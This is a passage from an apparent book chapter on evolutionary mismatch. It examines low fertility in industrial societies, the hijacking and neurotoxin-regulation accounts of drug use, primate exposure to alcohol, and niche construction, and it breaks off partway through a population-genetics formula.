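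Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, reported that wealthier and more successful people in modern societies tended to have fewer children than others. The exceptions were people who had their children between about 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. He called this pattern the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behavior as a product of natural selection.

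Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied that higher status still gives men more opportunities to father children. He asked men in Quebec about their sexual partners and how often they had sex, then estimated how many conceptions would have resulted without contraception. Higher-status men had no more children than other men, but status accounted for up to 62 percent of the variation in potential conceptions. He concluded that contraception and monogamy had broken the link between status and reproduction.

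Pérusse's estimate assumes that people would have behaved the same way without contraception, which is doubtful, because the risk of pregnancy is a strong reason to avoid casual sex. Even if the estimate is right, it supports only the view that striving for status is an adaptation. Pérusse thereby gives up the claim that the striving is adaptive today, so his defense of evolutionary reasoning is itself a mismatch explanation.

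### Fewer children with more invested in each

The main adaptive explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each. The ornithologist David Lack proposed in the 1940s that the number of eggs birds lay matches the number of young they can raise, and he tested the idea by moving hatchlings between nests. The economist Gary Becker later argued that richer parents spend more on each child instead of having more children. If that spending makes children more successful at reproducing, a small family could eventually leave more descendants than a large one.

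The advantage would have to be large. Compare a couple with four children and a couple with two. Suppose that every descendant of the first couple has two children who survive, and that every descendant of the second has a fraction *g* more than that. If the advantage lasts for *t* generations, the smaller family draws level when

$$2(1+g)^t = 4, \quad\text{so}\quad g = 2^{1/t} - 1.$$

| Family | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
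|---|---|---|---|
| Four children, then two each | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Two children, then two each | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Two children, then 2.83 each | 2 | 5.7 | 16 |

To break even in grandchildren, the children of the smaller family need twice as many children as their counterparts. To break even in great-grandchildren, two generations in a row each need 41 percent more. Some descendants therefore have to stop limiting their families, because a line in which everyone stops at two never catches up. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, describes this later increase as low-fertility families "cashing in" on their advantage, and finds no evidence that it happens.

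Better care could produce a large advantage where many children die. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008), a study of three generations in pre-industrial Finland, found that landless mothers gained less and less fitness from each additional birth because fewer of their children lived to reproduce. This was not true of landowning mothers.

Even if each additional birth brings a smaller gain, however, it still brings a gain. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, reviewed research on small-scale farmers and historical farming populations and found only one study in which women with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children. The data can be biased in both directions. Wealthy parents can afford many children and look after them well, which hides the trade-off. Parents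 who lose a child often have another, which makes high fertility look more harmful to child survival than it is. But if having fewer children rarely led to more surviving children in places where children often died, it is unlikely to do so where nearly all children survive.

### New Mexico and Sweden

In 1995, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and other colleagues tested the adaptive hypothesis that low fertility maximizes fitness. They interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. If the hypothesis were correct, men with moderately sized families should have had the most grandchildren, but they did not. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not make up for their smaller numbers by having more children themselves.

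Two generations may be too few for inherited wealth to have its effect. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for much longer. They used Swedish registers to trace, up to 2009, the descendants of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They also knew the occupation of the household each person was born into and how many children it had.

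Small families brought social advantages. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families of seven or more. The gap in university entrance was larger. The benefit was greatest in families that were already well off, and much of it passed to grandchildren and great-grandchildren, though it weakened over the generations.

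The reproductive advantage did not appear. Because descendants in 2009 ranged from the elderly to newborns, the researchers estimated each person's fitness as

$$W = \sum_i r_i v_i,$$

where $r_i$ is that person's relatedness to living descendant *i*, and $v_i$ is the number of children that descendant can still expect to have. A granddaughter who can expect 1.6 more children adds 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, and a daughter past childbearing adds nothing beyond the children she has already had.

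The adaptive hypothesis predicts that people from small families should have much higher fitness, but people from families of one or two children had an estimated fitness 0.12 standard deviations below that of people from families of seven or more. Cohort members who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the relationship was nearly a straight line. A trade-off strong enough to matter would have bent that line downward at the largest family sizes. The cohort averaged 1.7 children each, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

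The same data qualify Vining's claim about status. Sons from higher-status homes had more children than sons of unskilled workers, mainly because fewer of them remained childless. But *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women of higher position had fewer children in a Chilean cohort. Higher status can therefore go with more children or fewer, depending on the sex and the society. This gives the adaptive hypothesis little support, since even the more fertile Swedish men had small families in one of the world's richest countries.

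The Swedish study is observational, and people who love children may both have many and raise children who want many, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. It also covers one cohort in a country that stayed out of both world wars. Some theorists suggest that low fertility is an advantage in a catastrophe, when wealthy families survive and others don't. The catastrophe would have to be very selective. If one line has four children per person in each generation and another has two, the first is 16 times as large after four generations. A catastrophe that spared all of the smaller line would have to kill 94 percent of the larger one to make them equal. Colleran reports that modelers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which the low-fertility line wins.

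*Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, still gives the adaptive account, in which parents in industrial societies limit births to maximize their children's long-term reproductive success, though it mentions contrary research. The evidence supports the narrower claim that parents limit births in ways that improve their children's social position. This choice can be sensible and even generous, but it lowers fitness.

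### Why people have fewer children

Kaplan himself explained low fertility as a mismatch. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that humans evolved to adjust how much they invest in children according to the return on that investment. Among foragers, investment mostly meant food and teaching, and the same food supply governed how often a woman could conceive. In a money economy, investment and fertility are no longer linked in this way. Parents can now spend almost without limit on schooling, and good wages depend on it, so they keep investing long after the extra spending has stopped producing more descendants.

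On this account, parents' response is flexible but still goes wrong, as the body's response to food insecurity may. A child's prospects of wealth and status used to predict the child's reproductive prospects well, and parents still judge by wealth and status.

Kaplan's theory is one of several that explain low fertility by parents' economic reasons. Other theories emphasize falling child mortality or changes in what people learn from one another. Shenk, Towner and colleagues (2013), in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models*, compared all three kinds of explanation in rural Bangladesh. They interviewed 799 women and, according to Medical News Today, sorted 64 factors related to family size among the three explanations. The economic models fitted best, whether the researchers counted births or surviving children.

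Falling mortality matters, because parents who expect to lose children may have extra ones as insurance. But lower mortality should mainly reduce births and leave the number of surviving children about the same. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* reports that fertility fell from 6.3 births per woman in 1975 to 2.3 in 2011. Even if a quarter of the children born in 1975 had died and none of those born in 2011 did, survivors per woman would have halved, from 4.7 to 2.3.

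Shenk and colleagues' result does not favor the adaptive hypothesis over mismatch. Parents who limit births to pay for schooling fit Becker's economics, the adaptive account and Kaplan's mismatch equally well. The three differ in their predictions about grandchildren, so the Swedish data are especially important. The explanations may also overlap, and Shenk's team found signs that several causes worked together. Vogl's *Differential Fertility, Human Capital, and Development* (2013) adds some independent support for the economic view. In 48 developing countries, children from larger families had richer parents before 1960 but poorer ones by the end of the century. Vogl attributes half of the reversal to rising education among parents.

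Cultural explanations of low fertility focus on whom people listen to and copy. Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that relatives encourage one another to have children because they share genes, and that this pressure weakens when people leave home and spend their time with friends and colleagues. In later role-play experiments, participants who imagined advising a daughter gave more encouragement to have children than those who imagined advising a friend. That supports the assumption about relatives, but it doesn't show that losing their advice lowers a country's birth rate. Another possibility is that some people have few children in order to reach prestigious positions, and others copy them. Either process can spread a habit that lowers the fitness of everyone who adopts it.

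The best-known mismatch explanation of low fertility is also the simplest. Selection gave people a desire for sex, which was enough to produce children for most of human history, but effective contraception lets people satisfy that desire without conceiving. Here the trait is the desire for sex, E1 is any environment without reliable contraception, and E2 is one with it. This explanation has become a stock example in arguments about AI.

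Modern contraception cannot have started the decline, however. Births fell in France from around 1800 and in much of Europe before the First World War, decades before the pill. Couples married late, abstained or withdrew, so they must already have wanted fewer children. Colleran also notes that almost no theoretical work treats fertility decline as a simple case of adaptive lag, although the idea is well known.

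Matlab, the district of Bangladesh where Shenk's team worked, provides a test of how access to contraception affects fertility. From 1977 a program brought contraceptives, along with vaccines, to women in about half the villages. *Causes of Maternal Mortality Decline in Matlab, Bangladesh* reports that in 1979 fertility was 4.9 births per woman in the program's area and 6.9 in the area with ordinary government services. By 2005 the figures were 2.7 and 2.8. Easier access to contraception seems to have lowered fertility sooner, which suggests that many earlier births resulted from sex without a wish for another child. But the other villages caught up with only the ordinary services, so the program mostly changed when fertility fell.

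Yong and colleagues also apply their competition hypothesis to very low fertility. It is close to Kaplan's theory but emphasizes the pressure of rivalry rather than the returns on schooling. Goodman and colleagues suspected that small families might bring a bigger social advantage in countries less equal than Sweden, which would fit the competition hypothesis. Nobody has yet shown that a sense of competition lowers births when income, education and housing costs are held equal.

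Calling low fertility a problem also means judging it by welfare instead of fitness. A small family lowers fitness, but it can leave both parents and children healthier and better off. The evidence that low fertility is a mismatch in fitness is strong, but it isn't a reason to want more children.

### Whether low fertility can last

If large families leave more descendants, whatever makes people want them should become more common, as long as children take after their parents. Collins and Page (2019) argue on these grounds that fertility in rich countries will rise again. The size of the effect depends on inheritance. Suppose people have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.6. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so if we average over children instead of adults, the parents had

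$$1.6 + \frac{1.6}{1.6} = 2.6$$

children each, one more than the average adult. If a tenth of that difference passes to the children, average fertility rises by 0.1 per generation. It would take five generations, or about 150 years, to climb from 1.6 to 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population stable. Fertility in Bangladesh fell by four births per woman in 36 years, so cultural change could easily overwhelm selection of this strength.

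Low fertility could also reverse through cultural inheritance. In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modeled people who acquire their lifestyles partly from their parents, with some lifestyles involving more children than others. Fertility first falls as new lifestyles spread, then rises as the children of large families become a larger share of the population. In a more complex version, summarized in the Royal Society's *A fertile future?*, some people reject their parents' preferences, and fertility recovers without returning to its old level. It stays low only if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing. The models leave out governments, mass media and limits on resources, any of which could change the outcome.

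In 2016 Oskar Burger and John DeLong argued that demographers have no good reason to treat the decline in fertility as permanent. They pointed to selection for high fertility and the difficulty of keeping one norm of family size across a large, varied population.

A group with large families still has to keep enough of its children to grow. If couples have three children and 60 percent of them stay in the group, each couple leaves only 1.8 successors and the group shrinks. The Amish of North America have about six children per couple and keep roughly 85 percent of them, which leaves about five successors and more than doubles the group every generation. With contraception available, selection of this kind favors people who want children for their own sake or who belong to communities that expect them, but it would not restore the old connection between sex or status and reproduction.

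## Human exposure to drugs in deep time

Many researchers treat drug use as the plainest case of mismatch, in which a chemical sets off an old system for pursuing good things. Contraception allows the pleasure of sex without children but still requires a partner, whereas injected heroin gives intense pleasure without food, company or success of any kind. Critics dispute premise 2, that the environment has changed in a way that matters to the trait. They argue that animals have been eating psychoactive plants for hundreds of millions of years.

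### The hijacking model

Randolph Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge set out the best-known version of the mismatch explanation in 1997, in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*. Their account, now usually called the hijacking model, runs as follows:

1. Pleasure and desire evolved because they led animals toward things that raised fitness, such as food and mates.
2. Some drugs act directly on the brain mechanisms behind pleasure and desire. They give a false signal that a benefit has arrived.
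3. Desire ("wanting") and pleasure ("liking") are partly separate, so people can go on craving a drug that they no longer enjoy.
4. Pure drugs and direct routes into the body are new, so selection has not had time to build defenses against them.

Most accounts of drug reward center on the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens in the forebrain. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) summarize the research in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*. Dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards but not to fully expected ones. Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, cocaine directly and opioids by quieting the cells that inhibit dopamine neurons. A drug could therefore keep producing the signal long after the user had come to expect the reward. In *Why Drugs Please Humans* (Media Awareness Project, 1998), Nesse similarly argues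 that drugs bypass the built-in dampening of natural rewards.

The model also covers drugs that block pain or anxiety, which can suppress useful defenses. Nesse's *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse* explains that people mostly take such drugs safely because many defensive responses are false alarms, and blocking those does no harm. Defenses are a small burden compared with the dangers they guard against, so selection favored defenses that often respond when there is no danger.

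### Why a toxin would be rewarding

The anthropologists Roger Sullivan and Edward Hagen challenged the fourth step in *Psychotropic substance-seeking* (2002), arguing that humans and drug plants share an evolutionary history millions of years long. Nicotine, cocaine, morphine and caffeine are nerve poisons that plants evolved as a defense against being eaten.

The evidence is clearest for a wild North American tobacco, *Nicotiana attenuata*. More than 20 kinds of animal feed on it, from browsing mammals to insects. Plants genetically altered to make less nicotine lost three times as much leaf area as normal ones. A treatment that made plants increase their nicotine and other defenses reduced their losses to browsers, but it also cut seed production by 26 percent in plants that nothing was eating. Plants would not keep making defenses that reduce their seed production if those defenses attracted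 animals.

Sullivan and colleagues describe a *paradox of drug reward*. Neuroscientists explain drug use by the reward it gives, while biologists who study plants and plant-eaters explain the same chemicals as defenses that punish animals for eating the plant. These accounts conflict because evolution should not favor plant defenses that plant-eaters enjoy, or animals that enjoy being poisoned.

The hijacking model could avoid the paradox if our ancestors had rarely encountered such chemicals, because their brains would then have been under no evolutionary pressure to develop protection. Sullivan and colleagues argue against this with evidence from the liver. Cytochrome P450 enzymes change foreign chemicals into forms the body can flush out, and they handle over 90 percent of drugs in mammals. The enzymes took on this role about 400 million years ago, when plants and animals were spreading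 on land.

Humans ate more meat than other apes and cooked their food, so they might have needed the enzymes less, but selection has evidently still been removing harmful variants. Otherwise mutations would have gradually disabled the enzymes, which has mostly not happened. In a study of 11 of the genes in 93 people of varied ancestry, variation that alters the enzymes was only 27 percent as common as variation that does not. For CYP2A6, the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, the figure was 8 percent.

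Sullivan and colleagues also note that people in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey often have extra copies of the gene for CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down opiates and amphetamine-like compounds. Opium poppies are native to the Turkish region, and people in Ethiopia and Arabia chew khat, a leaf with amphetamine-like effects. The match is suggestive, but CYP2D6 acts on many other chemicals, and exposure to any of them could have favored the extra copies.

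This evidence shows that the human past was not drug-free. It counts less against the hijacking model, which requires only that pure drugs and direct delivery be new. An enzyme that clears a poison also doesn't stop people from wanting it. Smokers who break down nicotine quickly tend to smoke more, because each cigarette wears off sooner. But Nesse and Berridge themselves wrote that hundreds of generations of exposure would probably have produced resistance to the allure of drugs as well as to their harm. So the age of the exposure matters, but only if the drugs had an allure similar to that of modern ones.

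### Whether people regulate their intake

Sullivan and Hagen also deny that drugs give a false signal of benefit. Most people find their first cigarette unpleasant. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013) report in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'* that 0.6 milligrams of nicotine, about as much as one light cigarette supplies, can give a non-smoker nausea, dizziness and palpitations. Bitter taste receptors, liver enzymes and the brain's aversion circuits all respond to nicotine as a toxin, which makes it puzzling that people keep using it.

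Hagen and colleagues propose the *neurotoxin regulation hypothesis*, which holds that humans, like other animals, evolved a mechanism that balances the harm of a toxin against its benefits, much as the body regulates salt. Plant-eating mammals cannot avoid toxins completely, so they limit how much they eat each day, and some animals use toxins as medicine. Tobacco hornworms, the caterpillars that eat tobacco, grow less efficiently on food containing nicotine. But nicotine benefits them when parasitic wasps have laid eggs in them, presumably because it harms the wasps more than the caterpillars.

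They offer three main pieces of evidence. First, smokers adjust how they smoke when the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, which keeps the level in their blood fairly constant. Second, they put the lethal dose of nicotine for adults at only 30 to 60 milligrams, yet fatal overdoses among tobacco users are extremely rare. Third, children hardly use drugs. They looked at blood levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10. Of these, 1,111 lived with a smoker, but only 33 had levels above 10 nanograms per milliliter, and heavy secondhand smoke could account even for those.

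Each finding has another explanation. Dependent smokers may adjust their nicotine intake simply to avoid withdrawal. The traditional lethal dose is probably much too low. In 2014 the pharmacologist Bernd Mayer traced it to dubious nineteenth-century self-experiments and estimated that a lethal dose would be more than 500 milligrams. Smokers absorb 0.5 to 2 milligrams from a cigarette, so they would have to smoke hundreds in quick succession to reach that dose, and nausea would stop them long before then.

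Children's love of sugar shows that their reward systems work, so Hagen and colleagues argue that on the hijacking model drugs should appeal to them too. Restrictions on sales can't be the whole reason children rarely use drugs, because American children also drink very little coffee, which they are allowed to buy. Hagen and colleagues suggest that toxins are especially dangerous to a growing brain and that children evolved stronger defenses, including a keener sense of bitterness. That is plausible, but if a child refuses a bitter leaf, the drug never reaches the brain. The pattern supports an evolved defense against toxins in childhood, but it does not show that adults evolved to seek toxins out.

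### Tobacco and worms among the Aka

A mechanism for seeking out toxins could have evolved only if consuming them raised fitness. Hagen and colleagues' main candidate for the benefit is protection against helminths, parasitic worms that infect over a third of the world's people. Farmers have long used nicotine to rid livestock of worms, and several modern deworming drugs act on the same receptors as nicotine.

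The researchers tested the idea among the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin who smoke heavily, have many worms and can rarely get worming drugs. In 2014 Casey Roulette, Hagen and colleagues reported results from 206 Aka men:

- Men with more cotinine in their saliva had fewer worms.
- Two weeks after a dose of the worming drug albendazole, men had less cotinine than men who had taken a placebo.
- Among treated men, those with more cotinine picked up fewer new worms over the following year.
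- Among younger and older men, those whose genes made them break down nicotine slowly had fewer worms.

The second result is the most important because the researchers assigned the treatment at random and because a regulating mechanism should lead people to use less medicine when there is less to cure. The result is also fragile. *Drugs are bad...for pathogens*, a slide presentation by Hagen, Roulette and colleagues of what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same trial, reports that albendazole cut the men's worm scores to about a quarter of the placebo group's. The average difference in cotinine, however, was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and an effect on the average appeared only when the researchers accounted for the men's age or cannabis use. They also acknowledge that cotinine depends on how fast the body breaks down nicotine as well as on how much people smoke, and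 an infection can alter that speed.

Roulette's related study, *High prevalence of cannabis use among Aka foragers of the Congo Basin*, reports that about 71 percent of men used cannabis, compared with 6 percent of women, and that men with more of a cannabis by-product in their bodies had fewer worms. This is a correlation in one population, and Hagen himself warned in Medical Xpress' *Cannabis use in male African pygmies linked to decreased risk* (2015) against generalizing from it. He also told WSU News, in *Medical marijuana*, that nobody had directly shown that nicotine kills worms in humans or that cannabis kills them in animals.

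The Aka do not describe smoking as medicine. According to The Stranger's *medical marijuana in the congo basin* (2015), they smoke to gain courage on a hunt, dance better and work harder, and women prefer husbands who smoke. These reasons don't refute the hypothesis, which concerns an unconscious tendency, just as people can like salt without knowing about body fluids. But they are also sufficient reasons to smoke, whether or not a person has worms.

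Tobacco reached Africa from the Americas only about 500 years ago, and cannabis reached the Congo Basin from Asia within roughly the last thousand years, so the Aka cannot have evolved a taste for either plant. Sullivan and colleagues accept this and suggest that selection favored seeking out a broader class of chemicals that act on the same nerve receptors as nicotine. Nobody has yet identified the African plants that ancestral people would have used to get these chemicals, or shown that people who used them had more surviving children.

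If the hypothesis is right, smoking would still be a mismatch, but the novelty would be the absence of parasites rather than the presence of drugs. The trait would be a taste for certain plant toxins, E1 an environment full of worms, and E2 one without them. Sullivan and colleagues point out that smoking in rich countries now does far more harm than its effect on worms could offset, since people there live long and have few parasites.

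### Alcohol in ripe fruit

Alcohol does not fit the paradox because it is not a plant's defense against animals. Yeasts produce it when they ferment sugar, partly to kill competing microbes. The biologist Robert Dudley proposed around 2000 that its smell led fruit-eating primates to ripe, sugary fruit, so that a liking for alcohol helped them find calories. His *drunken monkey hypothesis* attributes human drinking to this inherited liking.

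Genetic evidence points to a long exposure to alcohol. *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate* summarizes a 2015 study by Matthew Carrigan and colleagues of ADH4, the first enzyme to break down alcohol during digestion. They compared the enzyme in 18 primate species and rebuilt nine ancestral versions in the laboratory. In most primates it has almost no effect on alcohol. A change to a single amino acid made it 40 times as efficient in the last common ancestor of humans and the African apes, about ten million years ago. The same change arose independently in the aye-aye, a distant relative in Madagascar.

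Carrigan and colleagues suggested that our ancestors were spending more time on the ground and eating fallen, fermenting fruit. Later work gives this idea some support. Dominy, Fannin and colleagues (*Fermented fruits*, 2025) argue that scientists have long overlooked how important fermented fruit is to African apes.

Maro, Sandel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, measured how much alcohol such a diet contains. They collected ripe fruit of 20 species that chimpanzees eat in Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire, and weighted each species by how long chimpanzees spend eating it. The average was about 0.3 percent alcohol by weight at both sites. Chimpanzees eat about 4.5 kilograms of fruit a day, so they take in

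$$4{,}500 \times 0.0031 \approx 14$$

grams of alcohol, or 1.4 standard drinks of 10 grams. Allowing for body size, that is like a 70-kilogram person having two or more drinks every day.

The estimate is rough. The researchers measured alcohol by three methods, and when they used two of them on the same five samples of *Parinari excelsa*, the fruit that chimpanzees in Côte d'Ivoire eat most, one measured more than twice as much alcohol as the other. If the lower reading is right, estimated intake at that site falls by more than a third. The study also found about as much alcohol in fruit that chimpanzees pick in the trees as in fruit they eat off the ground (0.26 and 0.27 percent), which weakens Carrigan's account of why the enzyme changed. But the researchers avoided moldy and long-fallen fruit, so they may have missed the fruit with the most alcohol.

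Exposure to alcohol doesn't prove that primates are attracted to it. Katharine Milton argued in 2004 that wild primates generally avoid overripe fruit. Campbell, Maro and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)*, studied monkeys in Panama that eat fruit with 1 to 2 percent alcohol in its pulp. Five of six urine samples contained traces of alcohol, but the monkeys did not eat more of the fruits with higher alcohol content. Captive aye-ayes and slow lorises, by contrast, preferred artificial nectar with more alcohol, up to 4 or 5 percent.

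The best evidence that apes will drink stronger alcohol comes from Bossou in Guinea, where people tap palm trees and the sap ferments in the containers. *Tools to tipple* describes wild chimpanzees using leaves to soak up and drink the sap, sometimes until they seemed drunk. They did so rarely, and only because people had collected the sap. A primate that gets small amounts of alcohol from fruit can evidently also come to like a stronger source.

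It is harder to get a large dose of alcohol from fruit than from drink. A person would have to eat about 16 kilograms of the chimpanzees' fruit to get 50 grams of alcohol, the amount in 160 milliliters of spirits. Eating the fruit over a whole day also gives the body time to break the alcohol down. People clear roughly a tenth of a gram per kilogram of body weight each hour. At that rate a 40-kilogram chimpanzee could clear 4 grams an hour, while 14 grams spread over a 12-hour day is just over 1 gram an hour. Maro and colleagues note that nobody knows how fast chimpanzees clear alcohol, and that one large meal of figs might contain 10 grams. Even so, *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* describes the exposure of Ugandan chimpanzees as too low to make them drunk.

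Human genes have changed since people began brewing, which also suggests that eating fermenting fruit had not prepared our ancestors well for drinking. Many East Asians carry a variant of the gene *ADH1B* whose liver enzyme breaks down alcohol up to 100 times faster than the older version does. According to *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, the variant probably spread with rice farming in the last ten thousand years, and it protects carriers against alcohol dependence. If alcohol drove its spread, rice wine caused harm that the earlier change in *ADH4* did not prevent.

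### Early tobacco, coca and opium

Archaeological finds of drug plants are recent compared with the enzymes that metabolize drugs. The oldest evidence of tobacco use comes from the Wishbone site in Utah's Great Salt Lake Desert. In 2021, Daron Duke and colleagues reported finding four charred tobacco seeds there, in a hearth where hunter-gatherers had cooked ducks about 12,300 years ago. Before this find, the earliest evidence was nicotine in a smoking pipe a little over 3,000 years old.

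The claim rests on only four seeds. Ducks might have swallowed them, or they might have come in with firewood, but the researchers argued that tobacco did not grow in the wetland where the birds fed and that it made poor fuel. They suggested that people chewed or sucked the leaves and stems, but the seeds cannot show how people took the drug, how often, or how much.

People in northern Peru were chewing coca about 8,000 years ago. In 2010 Tom Dillehay and colleagues reported finding chewed leaves there with lime, which frees the cocaine to pass through the lining of the cheek. Sullivan and colleagues cite such methods to dispute the claim that direct delivery is modern, because a drug absorbed through the cheek reaches the brain without first passing through the liver. They think these methods could be over 100,000 years old because chewing and smoking are so simple. That is possible, but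 the simplicity of a method doesn't show that people used it that early.

Opium poppies appear at farming sites around the western Mediterranean from about 7,500 years ago. Their seeds are edible and rich in oil, so early finds may be the remains of food. Stronger evidence of drug use comes from Tel Yehud in Israel, where Vanessa Linares and colleagues reported opium residue in pottery from graves of the fourteenth century BC. Pure morphine dates only from the early nineteenth century, the hypodermic syringe from the 1850s, and commercial heroin from 1898.

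Hagen and Tushingham (2019) criticize the hijacking model as widely accepted but never empirically tested. Archaeology alone can't test it, because plant remains rarely survive. It also leaves a gap between the few thousand years of known drug use and the hundreds of millions of years that plants have produced toxins.

### Dose and speed of delivery

How long people have been exposed to a chemical means little without the dose and the route. The brain learns most readily from a reward that immediately follows an action, so how quickly a drug reaches the brain strongly affects how addictive it is. Nicotine patches deliver the same drug as cigarettes, but over many hours, and they have very little appeal to anyone who isn't trying to quit.

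| | Nicotine | Alcohol | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of exposure | At least 12,300 years for tobacco; far longer for plant toxins in general | Over 10 million years in fruit; about 9,000 to 13,000 years for brewing | Perhaps 7,500 years for opium; about 200 for pure morphine |
| Older source | Chewed leaves, with blood levels peaking after about half an hour | Fruit at about 0.3 percent by weight, eaten all day | Opium taken by mouth, acting within about an hour |
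| Modern source | Cigarettes, which carry nicotine to the brain in 10 to 20 seconds | Spirits at about 33 percent by weight | Injected heroin, acting within seconds |

The mismatch in smoking lies in how easily and often cigarettes deliver nicotine, not in their potency. Wild tobaccos generally contain more nicotine than the cultivated kinds in commercial cigarettes, as Sullivan and colleagues point out. But cigarette smoke is mild enough to inhale deeply, and machines have made cigarettes cheap since the 1880s. At ten puffs per cigarette, a pack-a-day smoker gets 200 quick rewards a day, each tied to an action just performed. Liver enzymes and a dislike of bitter leaves would not protect anyone against that kind of learning. *Sugar Addiction* similarly accepts that people took small amounts of plant toxins in the past and places the mismatch in the processing that made them stronger.

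The novelty of alcohol today is that people can get it without eating kilograms of fruit. The preference for it may well be old, and harmless at the doses in fruit, which would make distilled spirits a supernormal stimulus. This explanation is similar to the one for sugar, and it does not assume that alcohol takes over a brain with no evolutionary experience of it.

The hijacking model is most convincing for opioids. Morphine acts on the receptors for endorphins, the body's own painkillers, and both people and laboratory animals take to it more readily than to nicotine. Most human populations had no contact with opium poppies until recently, and a history of eating other toxic plants would not have changed how their endorphin receptors respond. Sullivan and colleagues accept that heroin may be a case of mismatch. They object to treating it as the model for all drug use, because only 0.2 percent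 of Americans used it in 2004, compared with 34 percent who used tobacco.

That objection is fair for drug use in general, but the low figure for heroin reflects supply and the law more than how people respond to opioids. Deaths from opioid overdoses in the United States rose from about 8,000 in 1999 to about 80,000 in 2022, after doctors began prescribing opioids freely and dealers then began selling illegal fentanyl. If people do have a mechanism for regulating their intake of toxins, it fails badly with opioids, whereas nicotine users almost never take a fatal dose by accident.

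Even so, "hijacking" overstates how much control users lose. Hagen and colleagues cite experiments in which animals could choose between a drug and something else they liked, such as sweetened water or company, and most chose the alternative. Those animals had the same reward system as the ones that took drugs when nothing else was available, so a new drug is more dangerous to an animal with few other sources of pleasure.

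## Niche construction and cultural adaptation

A general objection to mismatch explanations is that people built the modern environment (E2) for themselves, so it should suit them fairly well. Most of the changes people make to their surroundings are meant to make their lives easier. They made cigarettes, stills and syringes, but also sewers, winter coats and vaccines.

*Niche construction* is the process by which organisms modify their own environment and so change the selection that acts on them. A beaver's dam creates a lake, and life beside a lake favors different traits from life beside a stream. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, give the earthworm as an example of how this can prevent a mismatch. Earthworms descend from aquatic animals and still have bodies suited to water. They can live on land because their tunnelling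 changes the soil so that they can draw in plenty of water.

Laland and Brown accept that every species lags somewhat behind its environment, since selection takes time. They deny that the lag is unusually large in humans, and suspect that it is smaller than in other primates. In their view, people close the gap in three ways:

- *Changing the environment back.* Clothes, fires and heating keep the body at temperatures it already tolerates, so a cold climate puts little selection pressure on genes.
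- *Cultural learning.* When people moved into crowded towns, they caught measles, smallpox and typhoid. Eventually they built drains, treated their water and developed vaccines.
- *Genetic response.* Where people have no such remedy, those with better-suited genes leave more descendants. Some yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred. Malaria spread, and so did the sickle-cell variant, which protects people who carry one copy.

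The last example shows that a genetic response can be a poor remedy, because people with two copies of the variant get sickle-cell disease.

### What population growth can show

Laland and Brown's main evidence is that the human population grew rapidly after people took up farming. This growth is good evidence that farms, towns and machines as a whole did not lower fitness, but it can't show whether a particular trait does harm. It is also weak evidence about health, because many skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition even though farming populations were growing.

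The argument from population growth has also weakened since 2006, when Laland and Brown did not expect the human population to decline for the foreseeable future. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the 2080s and then fall, because families have become small.

A deeper problem is that people build what they want, which is not always what benefits them. A heated house restores a temperature that human bodies could already cope with, while a sugar refinery supplies more sweetness than any ancestor met. Laland and Brown call the first *counteractive* niche construction, because it cancels a change, and call construction that starts a change *inceptive*. Only counteractive construction closes a gap between people's bodies and their environment. Laland and Brown accept that our taste for salt, fat and sugar shows adaptive lag, but they consider such cases exceptions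 and don't say how many there are.

The exceptions probably follow a pattern. People feel cold and thirst at once, so they quickly find out whether a remedy works. They can't feel their arteries hardening, and they enjoy the food that contributes to it. Mismatches should therefore last longest where the harm is slow or the cause is pleasant, and obesity, heart disease and smoking all fit this pattern.

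In 2014 Thom Scott-Phillips and other skeptics argued that the concept of niche construction only gives a new name to things that evolutionary theory already covers. Laland and Brown want to count niche construction as a cause of evolution alongside selection and mutation. Their best example is dairy farming, which changed human genes although no gene causes it. Skeptics reply that natural selection changed the genes, and that dairying altered the conditions for selection just as a change of climate would. The skeptics may be right, but the size of human adaptive lag does not depend on this dispute, because cheese and central heating reduce the pressure on genes either way.

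### How fast genes can respond

The formula used for the Turkana variants near *STC1* is an approximation that works when *s* is small. The exact version follows from the odds of a variant, $p/(1-p)$. If each copy of the variant leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation for every copy that the alternative leaves, the odds grow by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation, so their logarithm (the log-odds) grows by a constant amount:

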